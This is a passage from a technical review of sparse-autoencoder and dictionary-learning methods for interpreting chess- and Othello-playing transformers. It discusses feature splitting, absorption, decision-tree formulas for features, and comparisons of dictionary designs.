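$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{name}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{name}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

Adding one such feature per fact to the overall average closely approximates the activation. Subtracting Mary's feature and adding another name's feature changes Mary to that name.

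With a sparse autoencoder, the researchers remove some of the features active in the original sentence and add some from a sentence with the new name, changing at most $k$ features in total. They choose the features that bring the activation closest to that of the second sentence, then check whether GPT-2 predicts the same word as it would with the real activation. The features need not match names one to one. If a name is split across several features, different ones might be active in different sentences, and the search can choose whichever are active.

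Most of the experiments used $k = 2$, which allows removing one feature and adding another. Standard autoencoders did much worse than the supervised features, while two newer designs, Gated and especially TopK, came close. These autoencoders were trained only on sentences of this type, and standard ones trained on general web text did worse. Allowing more features helped standard autoencoders only slightly.

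The memorising dictionary described earlier could pass this test by replacing the whole sentence. The researchers therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. Changing one of three facts should leave the content for the other two in place.

Their dictionaries also show why a union of features can miss information that the features carry together. Many features fired for small, overlapping sets of names. In an idealised case, each feature fires for two names and each name activates two features. Each feature then has a precision of 0.5 for any one name, so none would pass a 95% threshold, yet the two active features together identify the name exactly. A chess dictionary could do the same with one feature for a knight on f3 or g5 and another for a knight on f3 or e5. Except in positions with knights on both g5 and e5, both features are active only when a knight is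 on f3.

The opposite problem occurred with the order of the names, a simple yes-or-no fact. The autoencoders often split it into ten or more features, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of sentences. These sets had no obvious meaning. Combining the features with a union would recover the order of the names and produce a clean match.

In chess, some piece placements tend to occur together, so the average activation for a knight on f3 would also include information about the pawns and bishops that usually accompany it. The method would therefore need to fit all the supervised features together by least squares, as Makelov and colleagues recommend when the facts are not independent.

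### Safeguards against lucky groups

A dictionary with 8,192 features and 768 piece-on-square properties gives more than six million chances for a feature to get a label. Features that fire rarely are the most likely to get one by luck. If the player to move has a queen in 80% of positions, a feature that fires in three unrelated positions has a 51% chance of matching that property every time. Cao and colleagues report that a feature must fire in at least ten positions to get a label, which lowers this chance to 11%. The real chance may be higher, because positions from the same game are far from independent.

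Testing on separate games exposes many of these accidental matches, since a feature that matched by chance will make mistakes on new positions. Each game must be entirely on one side of the split, as in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. Otherwise, a feature that responds to one particular game could pass the test. But testing on separate games does not remove shortcuts that apply to all games, such as the link between the move number and castling rights.

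A group of features matched to one property needs a baseline that uses exactly the same matching procedure. Karvonen and colleagues use a random network to measure how much of the score requires a network that has learned the game. Klotz and colleagues instead keep the trained network but leave the autoencoder untrained, then subtract its score to measure how much the autoencoder's training contributes. The untrained autoencoder's score rises with dictionary size because a larger dictionary has more chances of a good match, so each size needs its own baseline. A thorough study of chess groups would include both comparisons.

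Finally, it helps to limit the size of the group and report its F1 after each added feature. The next table shows these scores for three groups. The near-duplicates in the table are four of the ten described earlier, for a property that holds in 100 positions.

| Group | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal splits | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 1 |
| General feature and the one that absorbed 100 positions | 0.857 | 1 | – | – |
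| Four near-duplicates | 0.950 | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.884 |

A single score for the finished group would be the same for the first two cases. The sequence of scores distinguishes an even split from a nearly intact feature with one gap, and it shows that the duplicates should not be combined. A memorising dictionary would also be easy to recognise, because its F1 would rise slowly over hundreds of features. However, an uneven split into 300 and 100 positions would produce the same numbers as the absorption example. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to check whether the second feature represents a more specific fact or just another context for the knight.

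## Can a feature be matched to a formula built from several board properties?

A feature that matches no single board property may still match a formula that joins several properties with "and", "or" and "not". Researchers search for the formula that best predicts when the feature fires. This method describes features in a network's early layers very well, but features in later layers often require long formulas, and a long formula can fit a feature without explaining it.

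In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) matched single neurons in an image classifier to formulas built from several labels. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but with a longer formula they found that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. They measured fit by intersection over union (IoU), the number of places where the neuron fires and the formula holds, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. IoU ranks matches in the same order as F1. For this neuron, IoU rose from 0.05 with one label to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten.

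The same approach works for the features in the running example, where 400 of 1,000 positions have a white knight on f3, 400 have a white pawn on e4 and 200 have both. The formula replaces the board property in the F1 calculation.

| When the feature fires | F1 for "knight on f3" | Formula with an F1 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| For the knight, but only before White castles (200 positions) | 0.667 | knight and not castled |
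| For the knight, except in 100 positions with a bishop on g2 | 0.857 | knight and not bishop |
| When both the knight and the pawn are present | 0.667 | knight and pawn |
| When either the knight or the pawn is present | 0.800 | knight or pawn |

If absorption causes the gap in the second row, the formula includes the gap as an exception. But the exception alone does not prove absorption, because the formula describes only when the feature fires, not whether another feature supplies the missing content.

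### From a decision tree to a formula

Researchers working on Othello find these formulas with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a position, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. For the second feature in the table, the first question is whether there is a knight on f3. If there is, the next question is whether there is a bishop on g2, and the tree predicts that the feature fires only if there isn't.

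To turn a tree into a formula, one takes every path that ends in "fires", joins the conditions along each path with "and", and joins the paths with "or":

$$\text{fires} = \bigvee_{\text{paths}} \; \bigwedge_{\text{conditions on the path}} c$$

The result is an OR of ANDs, the same form as Othello's rule for legal moves. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path, so a tree of depth 4 can have at most 16 endings and one of depth 10 at most 1,024.

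### Formulas for dictionary features

The most extensive use of this method on a game-playing network is a UCLA master's thesis by Zhang (2026), *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on about 5.7 million random games of 6 × 6 Othello. For each test position, Zhang took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves, and 99.62% of these predictions were legal.

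Zhang then trained two kinds of dictionary for each layer, each with 8,192 features. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the layer's output. Transcoders replaced the layer's block of neurons, reading the block's input and producing its output from a few active features. The loss rewarded correct move predictions and few active features, with no separate term for accurate reconstruction.

To describe the features, Zhang wrote about 700 yes-or-no descriptors. They covered who owned each square, which discs had just flipped, which moves had been played, and summaries such as the stage of the game. For each feature, Zhang tried trees up to depth 10 and kept the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best-scoring one if none reached that. The table shows how many features had a good match.

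| Layer | Transcoder features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | SAE features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| Second | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| Third | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| Fourth | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| Fifth | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
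| Sixth | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% |

The share of near-perfect matches falls with every layer, but the share above 0.90 does not fall steadily. The number of near-perfect matches does not always fall either. The last layer's autoencoder has 280, more than the first layer's 221, but it also has almost seven times as many features.

Zhang attributes the trend to the first layer recording simple facts about moves and squares, while later layers work out which moves are legal, which requires checking several directions at once. Because the dictionaries barely changed the network's accuracy, Zhang also concludes that the remaining unexplained features reflect the network's own representations rather than poor training. This does not follow, because splitting and absorption can occur even when reconstruction is exact, so accurate predictions cannot rule them out.

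### Short rules and long ones

Many of the best matches have very short rules. One autoencoder feature in the third layer fires until someone plays on square 16, with an F1 of 1.000 (Zhang numbers the squares from 0 to 35). A transcoder feature in the first layer fires until someone plays on either square 22 or 27, also with an F1 of 1.000. In the second layer, a transcoder feature for the endgame fires when the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves, with an F1 of 0.959.

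The wording of these rules can be misleading. In Othello, discs never leave the board, so "nobody has played on square 16" means the same as "square 16 is empty". Zhang interprets the feature as a record of past moves, but the rule would fit just as perfectly if the feature detected an empty square.

Similar rules can also reveal duplicate features. A transcoder feature in the third layer has the rule "all four corners are occupied, and the left, bottom and right edges are full", with an F1 of 0.993. Zhang found 29 duplicates of it, and suggests that training may give more features to conspicuous patterns. The 647 features in this layer have 617 different rules, so this group accounts for almost all the repetition. In the autoencoder for the first layer, 617 features share 312 rules.

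These 30 features may detect a full board rather than the rule about corners and edges. In the game Zhang examined, the feature fired only at the 32nd and last move, when the board was full. Any feature that fires only on a full board would fit this rule and many others about particular squares.

### Features that no formula explains

A decision tree may fit a feature poorly because the tree is too simple or because the descriptors leave out what the feature detects. To separate these causes, Zhang also trained random forests on the same descriptors, each combining the votes of 100 trees. If a forest succeeds where a single tree fails, the descriptors contain the necessary information but the single tree is too simple to use it well.

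For 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of autoencoder features, neither method reached an F1 of 0.90. For another 13.3% and 7.7%, respectively, only the forest reached that score. Zhang concludes that better descriptors would help more than more powerful classifiers.

The 20% figure for autoencoders may be too low. In this comparison, both methods exceeded 0.90 for 70.3% of autoencoder features, but in the earlier results, a single tree exceeded 0.90 for only 49.8% of them across all layers. Zhang does not explain the difference.

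The form of the rules may also be a bigger problem than the missing information. An encoder adds up weighted inputs, so it can easily detect that the player owns at least five of nine squares. Writing this condition as an OR of ANDs takes 126 clauses, one for each way to choose five squares from nine. A forest of shallow trees could struggle with such a feature even though the descriptors list every square's owner. Zhang acknowledges that trees handle this kind of feature badly.

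### Changing features in one game

A formula can predict when a feature fires even if the network doesn't use the feature. To test whether the network used the features, Zhang ran six experiments that changed them during a single 32-move game.

The clearest result came from the first layer, where one transcoder feature fires when the latest move is on square 32 and another fires when it is on square 18. After a move on square 32, Zhang swapped the strengths of the two features. The total probability of the moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. The network therefore predicted moves as if the disc had landed on square 18.

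Changing the model's representation of the board took more features. In the fifth layer, nine transcoder features had rules involving an opposing disc on square 8. When Zhang set all nine to zero, the probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. But the probability of the moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The same change in the third and fourth layers had almost no effect, perhaps because other features carried the same information or later layers restored it.

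A similar test on ten fifth-layer autoencoder features for an opposing disc on square 20 raised the probability of the corresponding moves from 20.0% to 34.1%. Two more experiments changed features that record whether a square has been played. Setting such a feature to zero sharply reduced the probability of playing on that square, as expected from its rule.

In the remaining experiment, a transcoder feature in the second layer had an F1 of 0.991 for a depth-8 rule that combined past moves, the board and recent flips. Setting the feature to zero at one point in the game raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. The formula accurately predicted when the feature fired, but it couldn't be used to tell that the feature was making the network's predictions worse at that point.

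Zhang chose the features, the game and the moments to change, and describes the experiments as case studies. The experiments show that individual features can affect predictions in ways that fit the features' rules, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Formulas for ordinary neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fits decision trees to the network's neurons, without using a dictionary. The trees have a maximum depth of 4 and use 320 descriptors, which record whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty", whether its disc has just flipped, and whether the latest move was there. Most experiments use trees that predict how strongly a neuron activates. The researchers then divide the leaves into "on" and "off" to obtain a formula. They also simplify the formula, for example by replacing "not yours and not empty" with "mine".

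To test the formulas more directly than by switching neurons off, the researchers replaced the neurons that the trees explained well with the trees' predictions, across several layers at once. OthelloGPT's accuracy remained high, but it dropped sharply when they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activity. The trees had therefore captured most of what these neurons contributed to the network's accuracy, including variations in strength that a yes-or-no score would miss.

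The study also shows that neurons with similar firing conditions can have different effects. Of the four neurons whose firing best matched "the disc on G2 has just flipped", two wrote "G2 is theirs" into the network's record of the board, while the other two had different functions related to G2. A formula that describes only when a neuron fires could not have distinguished these roles. The same limitation applies to formulas for dictionary features, because the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, can differ from the decoder, which determines what it writes.

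Zhang argues that sparse dictionaries separate concepts that ordinary neurons mix together, citing F1 scores above 0.99 for dictionary features and a limit of about 0.8 on R² for neurons. But F1 and R², the share of variation in activity that a tree explains, measure different things. Zhang also used a smaller board, deeper trees and more descriptors, and does not report results for the ordinary neurons of the 6 × 6 network. A fair comparison would fit the same trees to neurons and features from the same layer and score both the same way.

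The apparent difference between layers also depends partly on the cut-off. With a cut-off of R² = 0.7, neurons that follow rules in OthelloGPT are most common in the sixth and seventh of eight layers. In Zhang's fourth and fifth layers, only 4% to 5% of transcoder features exceed an F1 of 0.99, but about half exceed 0.90.

Recent work on language models gives another reason to test neurons directly. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function, but notes that the estimate depends on what counts as one thing. In Othello, a neuron might fire when any of five lines of discs makes the same move legal. Its one function could be to predict that move, even though describing when it fires takes a formula with five clauses. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model given short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model could distinguish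 passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap look instead at what a neuron adds to the output, which could distinguish the different roles of the G2 neurons.

### How sampling can raise the scores

Zhang trained and tested the trees on samples with equal numbers of positions where a feature fired and where it did not. Most features don't fire in most positions, so these balanced samples can make a formula that is too broad look accurate. In the first layer's transcoder, for example, about 14 of the 543 features that ever fire are active at once, so the average feature fires in 2.5% of positions.

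Suppose a feature fires in 1,000 of 40,000 positions. A formula holds in 990 of those positions and also in 1% of the others, which is 390 positions. Its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 990}{2 \times 990 + 390 + 10} = 0.83$$

In a balanced sample with 1,000 positions where the feature is inactive, the formula would be true in only about 10 of them, so F1 would rise to 0.99. An exact rule such as "nobody has played on square 16" has an F1 of 1 in both samples, but long approximate rules could have a much lower F1 in ordinary play than in a balanced sample.

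Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar problem when half of their sample consisted of the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly. Adding false labels lowered the correlation between the labels and the neuron's activity for only 60% of neurons, compared with almost all neurons under uniform sampling.

Small samples may also have raised some of Zhang's scores. To be included in the analysis, a feature needed only three positions where it fired and three where it did not. If 700 independent descriptors each held in half of all positions, about 22 would perfectly separate those six positions by chance. Testing on other positions helps only if the feature fires in enough of them.

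Zhang used separate validation positions, but used the same ones both to choose each tree's depth by F1 and to calculate the reported score. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using different data to find an explanation and to evaluate it. A third set of positions, sampled at their natural frequencies, would give a fairer score.

### How long should a formula be?

A longer formula can fit more cases, but it becomes harder to understand and more likely to match by chance. For the 512 image neurons that Mu and Andreas studied, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, and improved little after that. For neurons in a language model, the average was still rising beyond 30 labels.

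A neuron that matches a long formula may not represent a single concept. Mu and Andreas examined 128 image neurons using formulas of length 10 and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A formula that joins such concepts with "or" can describe a neuron accurately without explaining why it responds to all of them.

Zhang finds that trees exceed an F1 of 0.90 for 70.8% of transcoder features in the last layer, but says that most of these matches come from deep trees that people cannot really understand. In the fifth layer, 74% of the interpretable features need trees of depth 5 to 10. A formula that lists hundreds of separate boards could fit a feature perfectly without usefully explaining it.

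A limit that is too strict causes the opposite problem. A legal move that flanks three discs involves five conditions: an empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own. A tree of depth 4 cannot check them all. Even a formula with short clauses may need a deep tree. Suppose a corner move is legal if it flanks exactly one disc in any of three directions. The formula has three clauses with three conditions each, but the tree may need a depth of seven because it has to rule out one direction before checking the next.

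The best formula length also depends on the available descriptors. Zhang's descriptors include the number of legal moves and how they are spread over the board, but the thesis does not mention one for whether a particular move is legal. A feature for "square 17 is a legal move" would need only one condition if that descriptor were available, but otherwise the tree has to reconstruct much of the flanking rule from individual squares. Researchers should choose the descriptors before looking at the features, because adding a new descriptor for every unexplained feature would make all the formulas short without explaining anything.

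Even with a fixed length, searching every formula is difficult. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the number of possible formulas with up to $n$ properties as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c^{k-1}\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}(m-i)$$

where $m$ is the number of available properties and $c$ the number of ways to join them. With 700 descriptors and three ways to join them ("and", "or" and "and not"), there are about 3.1 billion formulas of up to three descriptors, counting different orders separately.

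Mu and Andreas therefore kept only the ten best formulas at each length and extended those. This shortcut can miss a good formula whose parts fit poorly on their own. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from earlier searches were not the best available. Board properties overlap constantly because many hold in the same position. Decision trees usually take a similar shortcut by choosing one question at a time, so a low F1 does not prove that no short formula exists.

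One way to balance fit and length is to report the best F1 for each number of conditions. If a feature reaches 0.95 with two conditions and 0.96 with ten, the shorter formula is probably the better explanation. If it reaches 0.50 with two and 0.96 with ten, the feature may combine many facts, or it may track a simple fact that no single descriptor covers.

### Do the formulas cover the rules?

The features in a dictionary can all have high F1 scores without covering every rule of the game. For example, 100 features that each detect whether someone has played on a particular square could all have an F1 of 1, but the dictionary might still have no feature for who owns the discs or which moves flank them.

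A 6 × 6 Othello board has 316 patterns that make a move legal, and the last three transcoder layers in Zhang have only 119 features with an F1 above 0.99. That is too few to cover the patterns one by one, but 32 features would be enough if each detected every pattern that makes a move legal on a different one of the 32 playable squares. The number of well-matched features is therefore a poor measure of coverage without a list of the patterns in their formulas.

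*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* includes a tool that takes a board pattern, such as an empty square followed by an opposing disc and a friendly one, and lists the neurons whose formulas respond to it. The experiments that switched off such neurons covered only two patterns per square. A fuller test would run every legal-move pattern through the tool, record which have no matching neuron, and check whether the network can still use those patterns to find legal moves.

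## Do dictionaries built to reduce splitting and absorption match board properties better?

In the main test so far, Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which greatly reduce splitting and absorption in a language model, scored about the same as older designs on ChessGPT. Researchers have raised the game scores with other changes, such as a different sparsity penalty, that do little to reduce splitting or absorption. One of several possible reasons the Matryoshka autoencoders did no better is that the usual scores would barely change if absorption fell.

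### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first few features, the next adds more, and the largest contains them all. Each one has to reconstruct the activations without the features that come after it, so the loss adds up the errors of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2$$

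Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes. A penalty or a limit on active features applies as usual.

Absorption normally lowers the loss because a specific feature can supply the general content, but in a nested design the smaller dictionaries may not contain the specific feature. Suppose the player to move has a queen on d4 in 5% of positions and a queen elsewhere in 20%, and the smallest dictionary has only the general queen feature. Without absorption, this dictionary misses only the specific part of the d4 positions, for a squared error of 1. With full absorption, the general feature does not activate in those positions and the error is 2, which raises the average loss by 0.05. Absorption also lowers the average total strength by at most 0.05 in each of the two dictionaries, but this reduces the loss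 by at most 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

The design also discourages splitting. A small dictionary has too few features to represent every fragment of a common property separately, so it tends to learn the general feature, and later features add the detail.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports large reductions in absorption and splitting on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The full Matryoshka dictionary had 65,536 features, and its smallest nested dictionary had 2,048. With an average of 40 active features, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed an average of one feature per first letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

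Composition also seemed to fall. A second autoencoder trained on the Matryoshka decoder directions explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for ordinary dictionaries, so the Matryoshka features had less content in common. Each decoder direction was also less similar to its nearest neighbour. *Tree SAE* (2026), another design that arranges features in a hierarchy, also measures composition by this similarity. This measure is indirect because absorption and splitting also produce similar directions.

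### Penalties on similar features

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) penalise pairs of features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity, which pushes the directions towards right angles. On language models, they report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features than with ordinary autoencoders.

The examples from earlier sections show what such a penalty can detect. If a feature for a queen on d4 fully absorbs the general queen feature, the similarity between their directions is 0.71. A feature for a pawn and knight together has the same similarity to the separate feature for each piece. If the knight feature splits into one for before castling and one for after, their similarity is 0.83. But if a dictionary has only the pair feature and none for the pawn or knight alone, the penalty can't detect the composition, because there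 is no similar direction to penalise.

The penalty could also push apart features that should be similar. Probes on OthelloGPT suggest that the directions for "mine on c4" and "mine on d4" share a component. If so, the penalty would pull the features for these squares away from the directions the network uses.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C²R* that absorption is about when features fire, which a penalty on decoder directions affects only indirectly. Their own penalty uses how strongly features fire across a whole batch of inputs. It pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in direction, takes the square root of each one's summed squared strengths over the batch, and adds the two results. It then weights this sum by how similar the two directions are, so that unrelated features do not merge.

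The next table compares this sum, before weighting, with the ordinary penalty. In the first two rows, 200 of 1,000 positions have only the general property and 50 have both the general and the specific one. In the last two rows, a knight is on f3 in 400 positions. All decoder directions have length 1.

| Features | Ordinary penalty (total strength) | Sum used in C²R |
|---|---|---|
| General and specific, no absorption | 300 | 22.9 |
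| General and specific, full absorption | 271 | 24.1 |
| One knight feature | 400 | 20.0 |
| Two equal halves of the knight feature | 400 | 28.3 |

The ordinary penalty is lower with absorption, and it is the same whether the knight feature is whole or split into halves. The C²R sum is lower for the intact features in both cases. Jin and colleagues prove that this holds only under a condition, roughly that the general content is common and strong enough. In a language-model dictionary with 65,536 features, 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined met this condition.

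### The test on ChessGPT

An appendix to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compares nested Matryoshka dictionaries with four other designs on ChessGPT. The comparison uses coverage and board reconstruction, which is the F1 of a board rebuilt from all the highly precise features. On both measures, Matryoshka dictionaries scored about as well as the others with up to about 150 active features, and slightly worse with more. All the designs tended to score best in the lower range.

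The researchers suggest that ChessGPT's small size may partly explain the decline. Its activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active features equal 29% of the number of dimensions. The largest number they tried on Gemma, which has 2,304 dimensions, was 320, or 14%. When so many features can be active, the autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well from directions that have no clear meaning on their own.

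This explanation covers the decline with many active features, but not why the nested design had no advantage with few. A small network does not in itself prevent the design from working, since the same researchers found that a nested dictionary prevented absorption in a network with 768 dimensions trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary for that network, a feature for female words did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. The nested dictionary also had features for both names, but its general feature for female words still fired on them.

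A second possible reason for the decline comes from experiments on artificial data in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). When the number of active features differed from the true number, the dictionary's features mixed directions that tended to occur together. If ChessGPT uses fewer than 150 features per position, every design should get worse above that point. That would fit the shared peak at lower values but would not explain why Matryoshka dictionaries lost more than the others.

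### Was there any absorption to remove?

Absorption may be rare for pieces on squares, since no piece placement implies another. Dictionary size also matters. On Gemma, the researchers found that the differences between designs grew with dictionary size, and their main results come from a dictionary with 65,536 features. Dictionaries for the game networks usually have 4,096 or 8,192 features. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the larger size did better on both game scores, which suggests that splitting and absorption were not yet the main limit on those scores.

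If absorption were common among piece placements, removing it should raise coverage. A precise feature that misses 49% of a property's positions has an F1 of 0.68, while one that misses 5% has an F1 of 0.97. Improving F1 by that much for even a third of the placements would raise coverage by about 0.1. Given the chess result, nested training is therefore unlikely to have removed much absorption from these features, probably because there was little to remove.

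The scores are much less informative for strategic properties. Castling rights are the best candidate for absorption, but they account for only 3 of the 140 strategic properties. Raising all three from about 0.81 to 1 would increase the average by 0.004, too little to see on a graph. Board reconstruction is even less sensitive to absorption, because the absorbing feature usually covers the cases the general one misses.

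A fairer test would report castling rights, threatened squares and similar properties one by one, and measure absorption directly.

Composition is a more likely cause of the low coverage for piece placements, since Karvonen and colleagues found many features for configurations of pieces. Nested dictionaries may not fix this. Suppose White has a knight on f3 in 40% of positions, a pawn on e4 in 40% and both in 20%, and the smallest dictionary has room for only one more feature. A clean knight feature leaves an average squared error of 0.24, assuming that the autoencoder's constant offset supplies the pawn's average contribution. A feature that points halfway between the two pieces' directions and fires for either piece leaves an error of 0.20. The smallest dictionary would therefore learn the mixture, and its part of the loss would preserve that mixture even though the full dictionary has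 room for a separate feature for each piece.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the same tendency in any dictionary that has fewer features than the network it represents. The tendency could be strong in chess because common openings make many pieces appear together.

### When all the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench*, the artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has complete labels, which remove the doubt about which properties to test. About two thirds of its 16,384 directions belong to hierarchies, in which a specific child direction can be active only if its more general parent is. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time.

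Of the five designs the researchers compared, Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the true features best, but their peak F1 was about 0.88, well below the linear probes' 0.974. Doubling the depth of the hierarchies did not change the ranking. Matryoshka's nested design can therefore help when hierarchies are common, but it does not recover every feature cleanly, even when all features are linear directions and the labels are complete.

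Reconstruction quality did not predict feature quality in the benchmark. Matching pursuit, which picks its active features one after another, reconstructed the activations best, partly by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, but it matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka dictionaries matched the true features best, despite poor reconstruction. The benchmark did not include OrtSAE or p-annealing.

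The benchmark's F1 could also favour nested dictionaries more than coverage does. F1 is averaged over dictionary features, so the thousands of true directions without a feature do not lower it, whereas coverage counts a missing property as a failure. A dictionary with cleaner features for common facts, but no features for some rare facts, would score higher on the benchmark but might not improve on coverage. This could have happened in chess, where some piece placements are thousands of times more common than others, but we can't tell from the published averages.

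### Changing how the penalty counts

Karvonen and colleagues did raise coverage with p-annealing, a training method they introduced along with the game scores. It replaces the usual sparsity penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^p$$

where $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training starts with $p = 1$, the ordinary penalty on total strength. After 10,000 of roughly 36,600 steps, $p$ begins to fall steadily until it reaches 0.2. As $p$ approaches zero, every active feature costs nearly the same however strongly it fires, so the penalty comes closer to a count of active features. The researchers adjust $\lambda$ along the way to keep the overall pressure steady. They do not start with a low $p$ because training then tends to get stuck in poor solutions.

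The method mainly addresses shrinkage, the tendency of the ordinary penalty to make features fire too weakly. Its effect on other problems depends on how the cost changes with $p$:

| Active features | Cost at $p = 1$ | Cost at $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One knight feature, strength 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical knight features, strength 0.5 each | 1 | 1.74 |
| Separate pawn and knight features, strength 1 each | 2 | 2 |
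| One feature for both pieces, strength 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.07 |

With p-annealing, duplicate features increase the penalty, which they don't do under the ordinary penalty. But combining the pawn and the knight into one feature now reduces the penalty by 46% instead of 29%. The same figures apply to full absorption, where one feature of strength 1.41 replaces two of strength 1. In principle, p-annealing therefore strengthens the incentive for both composition and absorption. On Gemma, it was among the six older designs that had more absorption and splitting than Matryoshka dictionaries.

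In the games, standard autoencoders with p-annealing consistently had higher coverage than those with a constant penalty. They scored about as well as Gated autoencoders, which calculate separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, and need 50% more computation to run. Karvonen and colleagues did not test which effect of p-annealing was responsible. Fewer duplicate features would leave more room for piece placements that the dictionary lacked, which would raise coverage even if composition got slightly worse.

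### Building sparsity into the network

MoE-X, the chess network by Yang and colleagues, does not use an autoencoder. Each layer contains eight expert sub-networks, and a router sends each character of the game text to two of them. The routing favours experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. The experts also use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, so most neurons are inactive at any moment. The design is meant to stop single neurons from responding to unrelated things, and it has no specific remedy for splitting or absorption.

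MoE-X scored moderately higher on coverage than an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters, and much higher on board reconstruction, where it came close to the 0.85 of the best sparse autoencoder on ChessGPT. Part of this gain came from starting MoE-X's training with the weights of an ordinary network that had already learned chess.

| Network | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
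|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary, with further training | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from an ordinary network | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The researchers also added the two new parts separately to a standard network with experts. With neither part, coverage was 0.424 and reconstruction was 0.734. Adding only ReLU raised reconstruction to 0.829 but left coverage at 0.418. With both parts, reconstruction was 0.840 and coverage was 0.428. ReLU evidently produced more neurons precise enough to help rebuild the board, but hardly any that matched individual properties better.

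Splitting would produce this pattern, with each neuron reliably detecting only some cases of a property. The router could cause splits. If it sends positions with a knight on f3 to different experts depending on the rest of the board, each expert needs its own neuron for the knight. Yang and colleagues did not test for this.

### Eight designs on OthelloGPT

Cao and colleagues compared eight dictionary designs on OthelloGPT: standard, Gated, both of these with p-annealing, TopK, BatchTopK and two versions of SpaDE, in which a feature fires according to how close the activation is to a stored example. Their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, despite similar numbers of active features. The comparison did not include Matryoshka dictionaries or OrtSAE.

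Designs can differ greatly in how many features are active, which would make a direct comparison misleading. Cao and colleagues therefore took the best-scoring version of each design, averaged the eight L0 values to get a target of about 219, and chose each design's version closest to that target.

Even so, the wide range of scores is hard to attribute to design alone. Karvonen and colleagues trained five of the dictionaries on the original activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled activations. The comparison also included only one dictionary per design, and the shared target may have suited some designs better than others. Coverage does little to separate the best designs, because even the highest scores were near 0.5, and the scoring program caps scores at 0.667.

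Cao and colleagues used the dictionaries for a different purpose, to detect illegal moves without matching any feature to a rule. Their detector measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert \mathbf{z}_t - \mathbf{z}_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ is either the raw activation after move $t$ or the list of all 8,192 feature strengths. The detector compares each step with the usual step at that point in legal games. It then compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. Unusually short steps after the suspect move count as a sign that the move was illegal.

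To test the detector, the researchers replaced one move in each of 500 games with an illegal one. For comparison, they replaced the same move with a different legal one and left the rest of the game unchanged. On raw activations, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. It was better at detecting moves that failed to flank a disc (0.76) than moves onto occupied squares (0.60). Several dictionaries improved the overall result, and the Gated one raised it most, to about 0.75.

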